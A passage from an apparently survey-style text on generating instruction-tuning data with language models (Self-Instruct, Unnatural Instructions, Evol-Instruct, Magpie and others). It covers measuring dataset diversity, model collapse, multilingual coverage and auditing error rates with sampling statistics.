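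The filter compares wording, which is only a rough guide to whether two tasks are the same. "Count the letters and vowels in the word below", also a made-up example, describes the same task as the original. But only "and" and "vowels" match in order, so it scores 0.19 and the filter accepts it. The filter rejects the consonant task, even though that task is slightly different from the original.

Other filters remove instructions that are too long or too short, or that contain words such as "image" or "graph", because GPT-3 handles only text. They also remove exact repeats, examples with the same input but different outputs, and examples whose output copies the input. None of these filters checks whether an answer is right. GPT-3 answered the instruction "What is your salary?" with Python code, and a reviewer found that only 54% of a sample was valid in every part.

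The resulting data has far fewer examples per instruction than templated data. FLAN can use a few templates for thousands of rows, while Self-Instruct has about 1.6 examples per instruction, partly because GPT-3 was prompted with the same fixed set of worked examples each time it generated inputs and outputs.

### Random inputs and careful outputs

In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 generated instructions with some randomness in its word choice, but generated examples without it. Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, used randomness for both instructions and inputs, to get variety, and removed it only for outputs, where accuracy matters more. They used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions.

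Unnatural Instructions prompts a model with three examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, followed by the label for a fourth, which the model writes. Each example has an instruction, an input and a "constraints" field, which might say that the answer must be one of the letters A to D, but no output. The prompts use only fifteen examples, in five sets of three, and generated examples are never added to them. With so few prompts, most of the variety has to come from how the model samples tokens.

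They used nucleus sampling to generate the tasks. At each position, the software collects the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 99%, then draws one at random in proportion to its probability. The same prompt can therefore lead to thousands of different tasks. For outputs they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. If the generator gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.4 as the answer to a question, greedy decoding will always produce "true", while sampling would produce "false" in about 40% of attempts.

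Honovich and colleagues filtered their examples less strictly than Self-Instruct did. They removed examples that lacked a field, copied an example from the prompt or exactly repeated another example, but set no similarity threshold. This left 68,478 examples. They then had a model rephrase each instruction in two less formal ways, often with a slot for the input, as in "What is the punchline to the following joke?" followed by the joke. These rephrasings are in effect templates that a model wrote, and they brought the total to 240,670 examples.

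Adding the rephrased instructions helped on most tests. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model's score rose from 16.0 to 28.1 on BIG-Bench Hard in its original wording, but fell from 51.9 to 49.3 on Super-NaturalInstructions. Honovich and colleagues suggest that the original examples imitate the style of Super-NaturalInstructions, from which the prompts came, so models trained on them alone rely too much on that style. The larger dataset could explain some of the gain, but on LMentry, a test of basic language abilities, rephrasing also helped when the amount of data was the same. These results are closer to T0's than to FLAN's, where extra templates made almost no difference.

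### What happens when the generator or the prompt changes

Honovich and colleagues also changed one part of their pipeline at a time. For each variant they generated 2,000 examples, trained the T5 model on them, and measured its ROUGE-L score on validation tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions.

| Change to the pipeline | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 writes the instructions and inputs | 48.7 | 44.2 |
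| Plain GPT-3 writes the outputs too | 44.2 | 4.1 |
| Prompt examples lose their numbers | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Prompt asks in words for new tasks, instead of numbering the examples | 48.7 | 46.9 |
| Generator does not see the constraints when it writes outputs | 46.9 | 43.9 |
| Pipeline has no constraints field at all | 46.9 | 41.7 |
| Generator writes instruction, input and output in one step | 46.9 | 45.2 |

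The last three rows start from 46.9 because the researchers ran those tests with the wordier prompt.

Plain GPT-3 was nearly as good as the tuned model at inventing tasks but seemed useless at answering them. Yet Self-Instruct also used plain GPT-3 to write its outputs, and the data worked for instruction tuning. Honovich and colleagues read the failed outputs and found that many began with the right answer and then ran on into repetition or irrelevant text, so the main problem was that GPT-3 didn't stop after answering.

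The two projects probably got different results because they prompted for answers differently. Self-Instruct showed GPT-3 complete worked examples and cut off its output when it began a new task. Honovich and colleagues gave it only the instruction, input and constraints, followed by the word "Output". A model trained on answers that run on too long learns to write them that way, and ROUGE-L penalizes every extra word. The score of 4.1 therefore shows that this way of getting outputs from an untuned model fails badly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model knew the answers.

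The drop from writing everything in one step also makes sense, because the outputs are then randomly sampled too. The wordier prompt may have done worse because its closing request interrupts the pattern of examples that an untuned text predictor would continue, although text-davinci-002 had been tuned.

The constraints field mattered more than the wording of the prompt. It also seems to explain why one of the five sets of prompt examples scored 41.9 while the other four scored between 46.0 and 46.9. Only one of the three examples in the weaker set had constraints, and 1,376 of the 2,000 tasks generated from it had none. The validation tasks come from the same collection as the prompt examples, and many require an answer in a fixed form, so the field might matter less for open requests.

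### Training on a model's own data, and distillation

The same pipeline can serve for training a model on its own data or for distillation, depending on which model writes the outputs.

| Data | Wrote the instructions | Wrote the outputs | Student | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | Own data |
| Self-Instruct with new outputs | GPT-3 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3 | Distillation |
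| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | T5 | Distillation |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | LLaMA 7B | Distillation |

Training GPT-3 on data it had generated raised its score on the 119 held-out tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. The training can't have added much new knowledge, since the data came from GPT-3 itself. More likely, the model learned to apply the knowledge it already had when given an instruction, and to stop once it had answered.

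Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, distilled text-davinci-003 into Meta's LLaMA, a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters. They simplified the Self-Instruct pipeline, had text-davinci-003 write the data from the same seeds, and trained LLaMA on the result. Five of the researchers then compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 in a blind test, using the Self-Instruct team's test requests, which were ordinary ones such as writing emails. They preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. They also noticed that Alpaca seemed to make up facts more often, so the near-tie doesn't mean that it knew as much as text-davinci-003.

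Distillation also requires permission from the owner of the model that generates the data. OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models, which was one reason the team limited Alpaca to academic research.

Wang, Kordi and colleagues found that GPT-3 did 10% better in human evaluation when trained on answers regenerated by text-davinci-003 than when trained on its own answers. Together with the ablations by Honovich and colleagues, this suggests that a strong generator matters more for the answers than for the requests.

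### Making instructions harder

Instructions from a loop like Self-Instruct tend to be easy. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which starts from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and has ChatGPT rewrite them over four rounds. In each round, the software picks one of six prompts at random for each instruction. Five make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more specific, requiring more reasoning steps or adding complicated input such as a table or code. With the sixth, ChatGPT writes a new instruction in the same field but on a rarer subject.

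Each rewrite should make the task only slightly harder, and the constraint prompt limits ChatGPT to adding 10 to 20 words. In a made-up example, the vowel task might gain the words "then list the vowels in alphabetical order without repeating any of them". The next round could start from that version and make it harder again. ChatGPT then answers each new instruction.

Evol-Instruct discards a rewritten instruction if ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the old one, or if it contains leftover phrases from the prompt, such as "rewritten prompt". It also discards an instruction if the answer contains only punctuation and very common words, or if the answer is under 80 words long and includes "sorry". The last rule is meant to catch tasks that are too hard for ChatGPT, but it probably removes many refusals too, since they can also be short apologies. When a rewritten instruction fails any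 of these checks, the old one goes back into the pool for another attempt.

The final set has about 250,000 instructions, including the originals and every successful version. The researchers tested the set by training LLaMA 7B on a sample of 70,000 and comparing the resulting model with Vicuna, which was trained on about the same number of ShareGPT conversations. Human judges preferred the Evol-Instruct model by 12.4 percentage points on the team's own test, which has many hard questions, and by 3.8 points on Vicuna's test, which is mostly easy.

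A weakness of the method is that people must write the rules for making instructions harder, and rules written for one field do not carry over to others. A rule that asks for a program to use less memory, for example, makes sense for code but not for conversation. In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024), the model works out the rules itself. It lists ways to complicate each instruction, makes a plan from them, rewrites the instruction and reviews the result for anything unreasonable.

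### Doing without seed tasks

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Magpie* that a chat model will write a user's request when given almost no prompt. In normal use, software puts a marker before the user's message and another before the model's reply. Magpie supplies only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continues with the most likely text, which is a request. The software then sends that request back to the model in the usual way and records the answer.

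It is not entirely clear why this method produces good requests even from models instruction-tuned with the standard loss, which ignores the prompt and so should not teach them to write requests. Xu, Jiang and colleagues guess that the models retain some memory of the requests they saw in training, but leave the question open.

The researchers used two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to generate 4 million instructions with answers. Over half of the larger model's instructions are requests for information. Placing a description of the chatbot's purpose before the user's marker can steer the instructions towards a subject such as mathematics or a language such as Chinese. To find repeats, the researchers converted each instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distance to its nearest neighbour. Unlike ROUGE-L, this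 method can catch instructions that mean the same thing but are worded differently.

Magpie needs no seed tasks, but it does need a chat model already trained on instructions. Meta used more than 10 million examples to train Llama 3, so the human work was done earlier and is easy to overlook. Magpie's data is also hard to classify as either self-generated or distilled. In the main tests, the student was the untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and one of the generators was the same model after Meta's tuning. This is distillation by the definition used here, but the student can gain little from that generator beyond the effect of that tuning.

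### Starting from web pages, imagined users or keywords

Another way to get variety is to give the generator something different to write about each time. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Real to Synthetic*, start from web pages. For each page, a model describes someone who might be reading it and why they might want help, then writes the request they would make. Given a medical abstract on thyroid samples, the model described a researcher developing a diagnostic tool and wrote a request asking how to design a test for several mutations at once while avoiding the weaknesses of current tests.

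The model learns the format from examples in its prompt, which Zhu and colleagues made by working backwards from existing requests. They collected 1.92 million conversations from existing datasets and kept 29,000 opening requests that met all seven of their criteria for a demanding task. For each request, they found a related web page and had a larger model describe who might have asked it and why. They then generated new requests from other pages, dropped those that met fewer than three criteria, and kept the highest-scoring ones on each topic, 1 million in all.

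*DS²-Instruct* (Xu, Samia and Liu, 2026) generates data for a single field, such as finance or medicine, from only a description of the task. The generator, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, first writes 50 keywords. In each of 100 rounds, the software prompts it with a random selection of keywords for five prerequisite concepts and five that are more advanced. Given "quadratic equation", for instance, the generator might add "factoring" and "conic section". Afterwards, the software uses the keywords to search a collection of human-written documents, and the generator extracts further terms from the retrieved passages.

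The generator then writes questions about each keyword at the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use to classify kinds of thinking: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. The questions therefore range from testing the definition of a term to requiring a judgement about it. The generator also writes questions about pairs of keywords, using the four levels from understanding to evaluating.

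To filter the questions, the software has the generator answer each one several times and counts how often each final answer comes up. If seven of ten attempts give 12, the agreement is 70%. The software drops questions whose agreement falls below a threshold and uses the most common answer as the output for the rest. This removes many unclear questions, but probably some hard ones too, and it can't detect a mistake that the generator makes every time.

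Xu, Samia and Liu compared DS²-Instruct with a version of Self-Instruct that used human-written seeds from the same field. Both methods used the same generator and produced 6,000 examples per task. Averaged over seven tests, a Mistral model scored 9.7 before tuning, 20.3 after Self-Instruct and 37.8 after DS²-Instruct. Part of this improvement probably came from giving answers in a usable form more often. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, the untuned Mistral model scored 8.6% and the Self-Instruct version 8.2%. Guessing would give about 25%, so both must often have failed to give a usable answer. The lead over Self-Instruct was smaller with a Qwen model, which scored 48.9 before tuning, 51.7 after Self-Instruct and 54.9 after DS²-Instruct.

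### Reasoning before writing a task

*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) goes back to seed tasks but has the generator reason before it writes. In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 is given example tasks and immediately continues the list. In CoT-Self-Instruct, the generator is given two seeds and first works out what they have in common and how to build a new task of similar quality. The method has separate versions for questions with a checkable answer and for open requests.

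When answers can be checked, mostly in mathematics, the generator writes a new question and solves it step by step. The researchers have a model answer the question several times without seeing how the generator built it, and keep the question only if the most common answer matches the generator's. This filter is stricter than the one in DS²-Instruct, which keeps any answer that comes up often enough.

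The table gives average scores on four mathematics and science tests for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The human-written questions are s1k, a set of difficult problems that also supplied the seeds.

| Training questions | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 893 | 44.6 |
| Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 42.7 |
| Self-Instruct, with reasoning only for the answers | 5,000 | 49.5 |
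| CoT-Self-Instruct, with reasoning for questions and answers | 5,000 | 53.0 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct after the agreement filter | 2,926 | 57.2 |

Reasoning about the answers added 6.8 points, and reasoning about the questions added another 3.5. The filter added 4.2 points while removing over 40% of the data. A smaller filtered set, no larger than the human-written one, still scored 54.2, so quantity alone doesn't explain the advantage over the human-written questions.

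For open requests, the generator lists the common elements of two seeds, makes a plan and writes one new request. Both seeds come from the same category, because mixing, say, storytelling and programming can produce unnatural requests. Open requests have no correct answer to compare against, so Yu and colleagues use a reward model, which is trained to score answers. They generate 32 requests from each pair of seeds, collect several answers to each request, and keep the request whose worst answer scores highest, presumably because a confusing request will get at least one bad answer. On two benchmarks of open requests, the average win rate was 47.4% with Self-Instruct, 53.9% with the new method and 54.7% after this filter.

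On the mathematics questions, these students wrote their own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. On open requests, they learned from comparisons between answers that the reward model had scored. This was not instruction tuning in the strict sense, because the generator supplied only questions and, at most, a short answer to check against, with no full answers to imitate.

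### Changing how the generator picks its words

Where a student does imitate full answers, the way the generator chooses each token still matters, as it did in Unnatural Instructions. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, compare the generator with the version of itself that had only been through pretraining. They tested the idea on requests from human chat logs, so only the answers are model-generated. The score of a candidate token $v$ is

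$$s(v) = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(v) - \log p_{\text{pretrained}}(v)$$

where each $p$ is the probability that one version gives to the token, given the request and the answer so far. The software picks the token with the highest score, but considers only tokens that the tuned version finds reasonably likely. Suppose that one token has a probability of 0.5 in the tuned version and 0.4 in the pretrained one, and another has 0.3 and 0.03. Greedy decoding would take the first. Their scores are about 0.22 and 2.30, so this method takes the second, whose probability rose most with tuning. The aim is for the answers to show more of what tuning taught the generator and less of what it already had from pretraining.

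Ichinose and colleagues tried nine pairings of generator and student. On WildBench, a test built from real conversations, students trained on these answers beat students trained on ordinary answers in all nine pairings. On MT-Bench, which has only 80 conversations, they won in five. A separate model rated the two sets of training answers about equally good, so the gain does not seem to come from better answers in the usual sense. The researchers take this as evidence that the method passes on the habit of following instructions more directly.

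## Measuring the range of requests each kind of data covers

Coverage is the range of tasks, topics, languages and phrasings that a dataset contains. According to *emb-diversity* (2026), which introduces a software tool for measuring it, many researchers assume that their data is diverse because of how they collected it. "Diverse" can mean several things. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from outside language research. Variety is the number of categories in a dataset, balance is how evenly the examples fall into them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. A dataset with twenty kinds of question about film reviews has more variety than one with only poems, proofs and recipes, but much less disparity.

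### Examples per instruction

A simple comparison is the number of examples per instruction. Longpre and Roberts count 4.4 million examples in the original FLAN data, which has about 620 templates, or about 7,100 examples per template. This is before FLAN's cap of 30,000 rows per dataset, which limits its 62 datasets to 1.86 million rows, or about 3,000 per template.

| Dataset | Examples | Instructions | Examples per instruction |
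|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN, before the cap | 4.4 million | About 620 | About 7,100 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 5 million | 1,616 | About 3,100 |
| Self-Instruct | 82,439 | 52,445 | About 1.6 |

Templated data varies mostly in its inputs, while model-generated data varies mostly in its tasks. FLAN combines the ten templates for a film-review dataset with thousands of different reviews, so the model is trained on the same few requests with new text each time. In Self-Instruct, the request changes in almost every example, but the same request rarely appears with two different inputs. Many examples have no input at all, and the inputs in the rest average only 12.7 words.

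The ratio doesn't measure how different the instructions are. FLAN's ten templates for one dataset count as ten instructions even when most of them are rewordings of the same question. Self-Instruct's 52,445 instructions probably include many that describe the same task in different words, since its filter compares only wording.

### Counting tasks and task types

Counting tasks instead of instructions avoids this problem, but each project defines a task differently. Wang, Mishra and colleagues warn that projects also define task types differently. They count 76 types in Super-NaturalInstructions and 12 in FLAN.

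Generated data comes without a list of tasks, so researchers have to sort examples by hand. Honovich and colleagues read 200 random examples from Unnatural Instructions and found 117 distinct tasks, 85 of which appeared only once. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next example will be a new task equals the share of examples whose task appeared only once, here about 42%. The full set of 68,478 examples therefore probably contains far more than 117 tasks. Longpre and Roberts nevertheless give 117 as the dataset's number of tasks, beside 1,836 for Flan 2022, which makes the generated data look much narrower than it is. Their estimate that only about 20 of the 117 tasks occur in Flan 2022 is better evidence of how much the generator added.

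The balance across tasks is less impressive. The ten most common tasks account for 66 of the 200 examples, and the top two, question answering and sentiment analysis, are both standard academic tasks.

Templated data has a different imbalance. Wang, Kordi and colleagues point out that academic collections are skewed toward classification, which makes up only 22% of their own generated instructions. Requests from real users also tend to be open, meaning that they have many possible good answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used a model to sort short English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model classified 26,070 requests as open and 8,817 as having only one good answer. Creative writing featured in 58% of the open requests. A dataset with one gold label per row can represent few open requests, although input inversion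 helps.

### Measures of wording

Wang, Kordi and colleagues used a parser to look for the main verb and its direct object in each of their 52,445 instructions. "Write an essay about school safety", for example, gives "write" and "essay". The twenty most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, cover 14% of the instructions. That share is low partly because the parser could extract a verb and object from only 26,559 instructions. Among those, the same 80 or so pairs cover about 28%.

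Counting verb–noun pairs also misses the subject of a request, so an essay about school safety and an essay about medieval trade count as the same. The method treats "write an essay" and "compose an essay" as different, and it leaves out questions such as "Which of these statements are true?"

"Self-Instruct: Aligning Language Models with Self-Generated Instructions" measured how much the instructions GPT-3 generated differed from the 175 seed tasks. It computed each new instruction's ROUGE-L score against every seed, kept the highest, and found that a decent number of instructions overlapped little with any seed. But a filter had already removed close copies of the seeds, and ROUGE-L doesn't detect paraphrases, so the result is better evidence of new wording than of new tasks.

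Vocabulary is an even weaker guide to the range of requests. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, tested measures such as the type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words by the total number of words. Good and bad instruction datasets got similar scores, probably because almost all of them use a wide vocabulary.

### Measures of meaning

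Honovich and colleagues used BERTScore to compare inputs within each dataset, matching the words of two texts using a language model's representation of each word in context. They drew 10,000 random pairs of examples from each of Unnatural Instructions and Super-NaturalInstructions. The model-generated inputs in Unnatural Instructions tended to be less similar to one another, which surprised the researchers because the whole dataset came from fifteen prompt examples.

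A random pair of inputs usually comes from two different tasks, so the test mainly measures how much inputs differ between tasks. Its result therefore need not conflict with the finding that templated data varies mostly in its inputs. Super-NaturalInstructions has many more inputs for each task, but Unnatural Instructions seems to have a wider spread of tasks. The test also leaves out the instructions.

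Other measures use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, like those used to find repeats in Magpie. The most common measure is the average distance between pairs. If a share $p_i$ of a large dataset belongs to task $i$, and tasks $i$ and $j$ are a distance $d_{ij}$ apart, the average is

$$D = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

where the distance within a task is taken as zero for simplicity. Suppose one dataset is split evenly between two tasks at a distance of 1. Half of all pairs contain both tasks, so $D = 0.5$. Another dataset is split evenly among ten tasks, all 0.5 apart. Nine tenths of its pairs contain two different tasks, so $D = 0.45$. The dataset with only two tasks gets the higher score, because its greater disparity outweighs its lack of variety.

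Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items, changing variety, balance or disparity while holding the other two fixed. They checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Average pairwise distance did well on simulated points, but on sentences from Wikipedia its correlation with the correct ranking fell to about half, and they advise against using it. The best measure overall was Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings. Its average correlation on the Wikipedia sentences was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. No measure responded to only one of the three components.

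The results also depend on the embedding model. Average distance measured both variety and balance poorly with one model and reasonably well with another. A model trained to represent writing style could not detect differences in topic.

### Duplicates and crowded topics

Yang and colleagues tested 11 diversity measures by building 53 instruction datasets of 10,000 examples each, some with many duplicates, and checking how closely each measure tracked the scores of models trained on them. The sum of the distances between all pairs of examples barely changed when a dataset contained duplicates, because pairs that are far apart dominate the total. Using only each example's distance to its nearest neighbour penalised duplicates too heavily, because any duplicated example then contributes nothing. Measures of how evenly a dataset fills the space of possible requests tended to undervalue datasets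 whose examples were unusually far apart.

Their own measure, NovelSum, adds up a novelty score for every example:

$$v(x_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\frac{1}{\pi_i(j)}\right)^{\alpha} \sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\, d(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two examples and $\pi_i(j)$ is 1 for the nearest neighbour of $x_i$, 2 for the next nearest, and so on. The factor $\sigma$ is larger in crowded regions, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two adjustments. Suppose one example has neighbours at distances 0, 0 and 1, two of them duplicates, and another has three neighbours at distance 1/3. The plain sum of distances is 1 for both. With $\alpha = 1$ and the crowding factor left out, the weighted sum is 0.33 for the example with duplicates and 0.61 for the other.

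NovelSum includes the crowding factor because models can still learn different things from similar-looking requests in mathematics or programming. Its correlation with the trained models' scores was 0.97. But Su and colleagues point out that in this kind of test, a measure can track scores without capturing diversity, because it may reflect something else that helps training. NovelSum may work well for choosing data even if it reflects more than coverage.

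A high diversity score also doesn't make a dataset representative of what people ask. In *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reduced the embeddings of 20,000 instructions from each of several datasets to two dimensions and measured how evenly they filled a grid. The Alpaca set scored 4.366, a set of real user conversations scored 4.649, and Magpie, which is entirely model-generated, scored 4.978. The real conversations may have scored lower than Magpie because users ask about popular subjects more often. Reducing embeddings to two dimensions also loses much of their structure, so small differences between these scores mean little.

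Whether human or generated questions are more diverse can also depend on whether wording or meaning is measured. *SELF-FOVEATE* (Li, Lu and Zhao, 2025) compared questions that crowdworkers wrote for two reading datasets with questions that four methods generated from source texts. On both datasets, the human questions shared fewer word sequences with one another than any of the generated sets did. But the generated questions covered a similar range of meanings, as measured by embedding diversity. Three of the four generated sets scored higher than the human questions on one dataset, and two did on the other.

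### Dependence on seeds and common topics

The constraints in Unnatural Instructions showed that a model generating requests tends to copy features of the examples in its prompt. Those examples and the subjects the model usually writes about limit the range of requests it generates. Generating more examples from the same prompts can add new tasks, but it adds many more examples of the common ones.

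Du and colleagues tried to correct this by choosing seeds from subjects that existing data neglects. They pooled about 7 million instructions from public datasets and had a model label each one with the knowledge and skills it required. Merging labels with similar meanings left 21,378 labels. They selected every instruction with a label that occurred fewer than 200 times, and some with slightly more common labels. They also added instructions that were difficult or combined many skills, and used Evol-Instruct to write new ones from this selection. The resulting set of nearly 1.5 million instructions scored 5.023 on their grid measure, only slightly above Magpie. They had discarded labels that occurred fewer than 100 times as noise, so the method may still miss the rarest subjects.

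Source texts can supply variety too. Li and colleagues have a model pick out individual facts from a text, combine facts from different parts of it, and find passages that use devices such as metaphor. The model then writes questions about each. On all three of their datasets, these questions varied more in wording and meaning than those from the other generation methods. The range of subjects still depends on which texts people choose.

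### Similar answers from different models

Using several generators should help if they answer differently, but their answers may overlap. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of 100 open requests from each of more than 70 models, and compared the answers' embeddings. For the 25 models they report in detail, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 (the maximum is 1) in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

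These figures are much higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 that the researchers found for random pairs of answers. But most of those pairs answer different requests, and the researchers describe the range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter comparison from pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. For example, one might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary.

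Some convergence remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river, and the rest were spread across many rarer comparisons. People might not give more varied answers, since the river is a very old human metaphor, but neither team had a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that models had written most of the crowdworkers' answers.

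Rewording the request helps somewhat. Some prompts asked for originality, and others told the model to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Under the strongest of these, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could classify. The effective number of ideas, which accounts for how common each is, rose from 3.3 to about 4, but the increase was not statistically significant. Rewording therefore seems to reduce the most common idea's share more reliably than it increases variety. These studies examined answers, so they don't show whether different generators also invent similar instructions.

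### Repeated training on generated data

Variety can also shrink when each new model trains on data generated by the previous one. Suppose 1% of the requests a model writes concern a rare subject, and the next model trains on 100 requests drawn at random from the full set. The chance that none of the 100 concerns that subject is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the next model stops writing about the subject, later models can't recover it from generated data alone. Researchers call the decline caused by such losses model collapse.

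*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which repeated training erased unlikely kinds of text. Other work found that the damage stays limited if developers keep the original human data and add generated data to it. Luo and colleagues followed this practice for five rounds with five small models. The models wrote new questions, and a stronger model checked the answers.

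Adding questions generated by Self-Instruct to the human data left all five models slightly above their starting average on four reasoning tests, but below the same models trained on the human data alone. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 averaged 43.5 at the start, 43.9 with the added questions and 44.6 with human data alone. Keeping the human data in the training set prevented a collapse.

The averages can also hide a loss of range. On school mathematics problems, training on generated data improved some skills the Llama model already had, such as handling money, but made it worse at others it was already weak in, such as algebra. This evidence is rough because a language model labelled the skills each problem needed.

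The researchers' remedy, KITE, asks for new questions about the skills that a model's mistakes suggest are weak. It also makes less likely tokens more common in those questions. If a token has probability $q(v)$ and is the $r(v)$-th most likely, its new probability is

$$q'(v) \propto q(v)\, r(v)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 get weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, which normalize to probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. KITE then keeps questions to which the model gives moderately inconsistent answers, since these are probably neither too easy nor too hard. KITE raised the Llama model's average to 45.2.

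Making the choice of tokens more random was not enough on its own. In a separate test on Wikipedia text, the researchers repeatedly trained models on data generated with the temperature, the usual control for randomness, set high. Each of the five generations predicted human-written text less well than the last, while models trained with KITE stayed about as good.

### Languages other than English

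People speak more than 7,000 languages, but most instruction data is in English. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) compares the main collections and adds two. The Aya Dataset contains requests and answers that fluent speakers wrote or edited. The much larger Aya Collection consists of existing datasets that the project put into templates or translated. The table also includes xP3, a multilingual version of P3, and Bactrian-X, which combines machine translation with generated text.

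| Dataset | Main method | Examples | Languages | Share in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Model-generated | 52,000 | 1 | 100% |
| P3 | Templates | 12 million | 1 | 100% |
| xP3 | Templates | 81 million | 46 | 39% |
| Bactrian-X | Translation and generation | 3.4 million | 52 | 2% |
| Aya Dataset | Human writing and editing | 204,114 | 65 | 2% |
| Aya Collection | Templates and translation | 513 million | 114 | 3.5% |

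Both templates and generation can therefore reach many languages, especially with translation. But the number of languages is a poor measure of how evenly the data covers them. The Aya Dataset averages about 3,100 examples per language, and its 2,997 registered contributors were spread unevenly across the world. Languages from Asia and Africa received 86% of all contributions.

The number of languages also doesn't show whether the requests suit the people who speak them. Singh and colleagues warn that translated data often misses cultural context and that hand-written templates tend to produce repetitive instructions and answers. For the Aya Collection, they had fluent speakers write the templates, but the subjects still come from the underlying datasets. For the Aya Dataset, they encouraged contributors to write about their own culture, history and region.

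Newer projects use models to go beyond plain translation. In *The Art of Asking* (2025), a model rewrites translated requests to make them more natural, difficult and varied, and the resulting data works better than direct translations. *UPDESH* (2025) presents 9.5 million generated examples in 13 Indic languages, designed to reflect local culture. It also reports that language models were limited as judges of culturally nuanced answers, and that the usual checks for fluency, correctness and diversity are often insufficient for such data.

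## Measuring how many examples are wrong

A dataset can cover a wide range of requests and still contain bad answers to many of them. Self-Instruct's filters don't check whether answers are right, and the gold labels used in templated data include mistakes. Most instruction datasets are too large to read in full, so researchers audit them by judging a random sample and using it to estimate the share of bad examples.

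### How an audit works

An audit should judge the instruction, the input and the output separately, because a nonsensical request and a wrong answer to a good request need different fixes. Wang, Kordi and colleagues randomly sampled 200 instructions written by GPT-3, with one example of each. A judge decided whether each instruction described a valid task, whether the input suited it, and whether the output was a correct and acceptable response.

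If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ sampled examples is valid, the 95% interval for the whole dataset is approximately

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

In Self-Instruct, 54% of the sampled examples were valid in every part, with a margin of error of 6.9 percentage points either way. Halving that margin would require checking four times as many examples.

| Part of the example | Valid | 95% interval |
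|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 92% | 88–96% |
| Input | 79% | 73–85% |
| Output | 58% | 51–65% |
| All three | 54% | 47–61% |

If the three kinds of fault were independent, only about 42% of examples would be valid in every part. The real figure is higher, presumably because a bad instruction or input usually leads to a bad output.

The formula fails when every sampled example passes, because it gives a margin of zero. A common rule then puts the upper limit on the error rate at $3/n$, so if all 100 sampled examples pass, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

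The interval also accounts only for random variation in which examples were sampled, not for the judge's mistakes. One of the paper's authors judged the whole Self-Instruct sample, and someone else might have been stricter or more lenient. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), two experts independently judged 222 examples. They agreed on 75.7% at first and on 93.2% after discussion. These examples were probably harder than average, since the researchers chose ones where language models disagreed with the original label.

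Honovich and colleagues judged 200 random examples from Unnatural Instructions themselves and found 113 (56.5%) correct. Nine had incomprehensible instructions, 35 had inputs that did not match the task, and 43 had wrong outputs. These add up to the 87 incorrect examples, so each example seems to be counted under only one type of error. Of the 156 examples with a usable instruction and input, 72% had a correct output.

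The overall results for the two datasets are too close to tell apart with samples of this size. The teams may also have applied different standards. Honovich and colleagues marked one example as incorrect because, according to its instruction, the input should have contained a list of countries and capitals, but it contained only a clue about a capital on two continents. The output was "Istanbul, Turkey", which is a city on two continents but not the capital of Turkey, which is Ankara.

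### Error rates with newer generators

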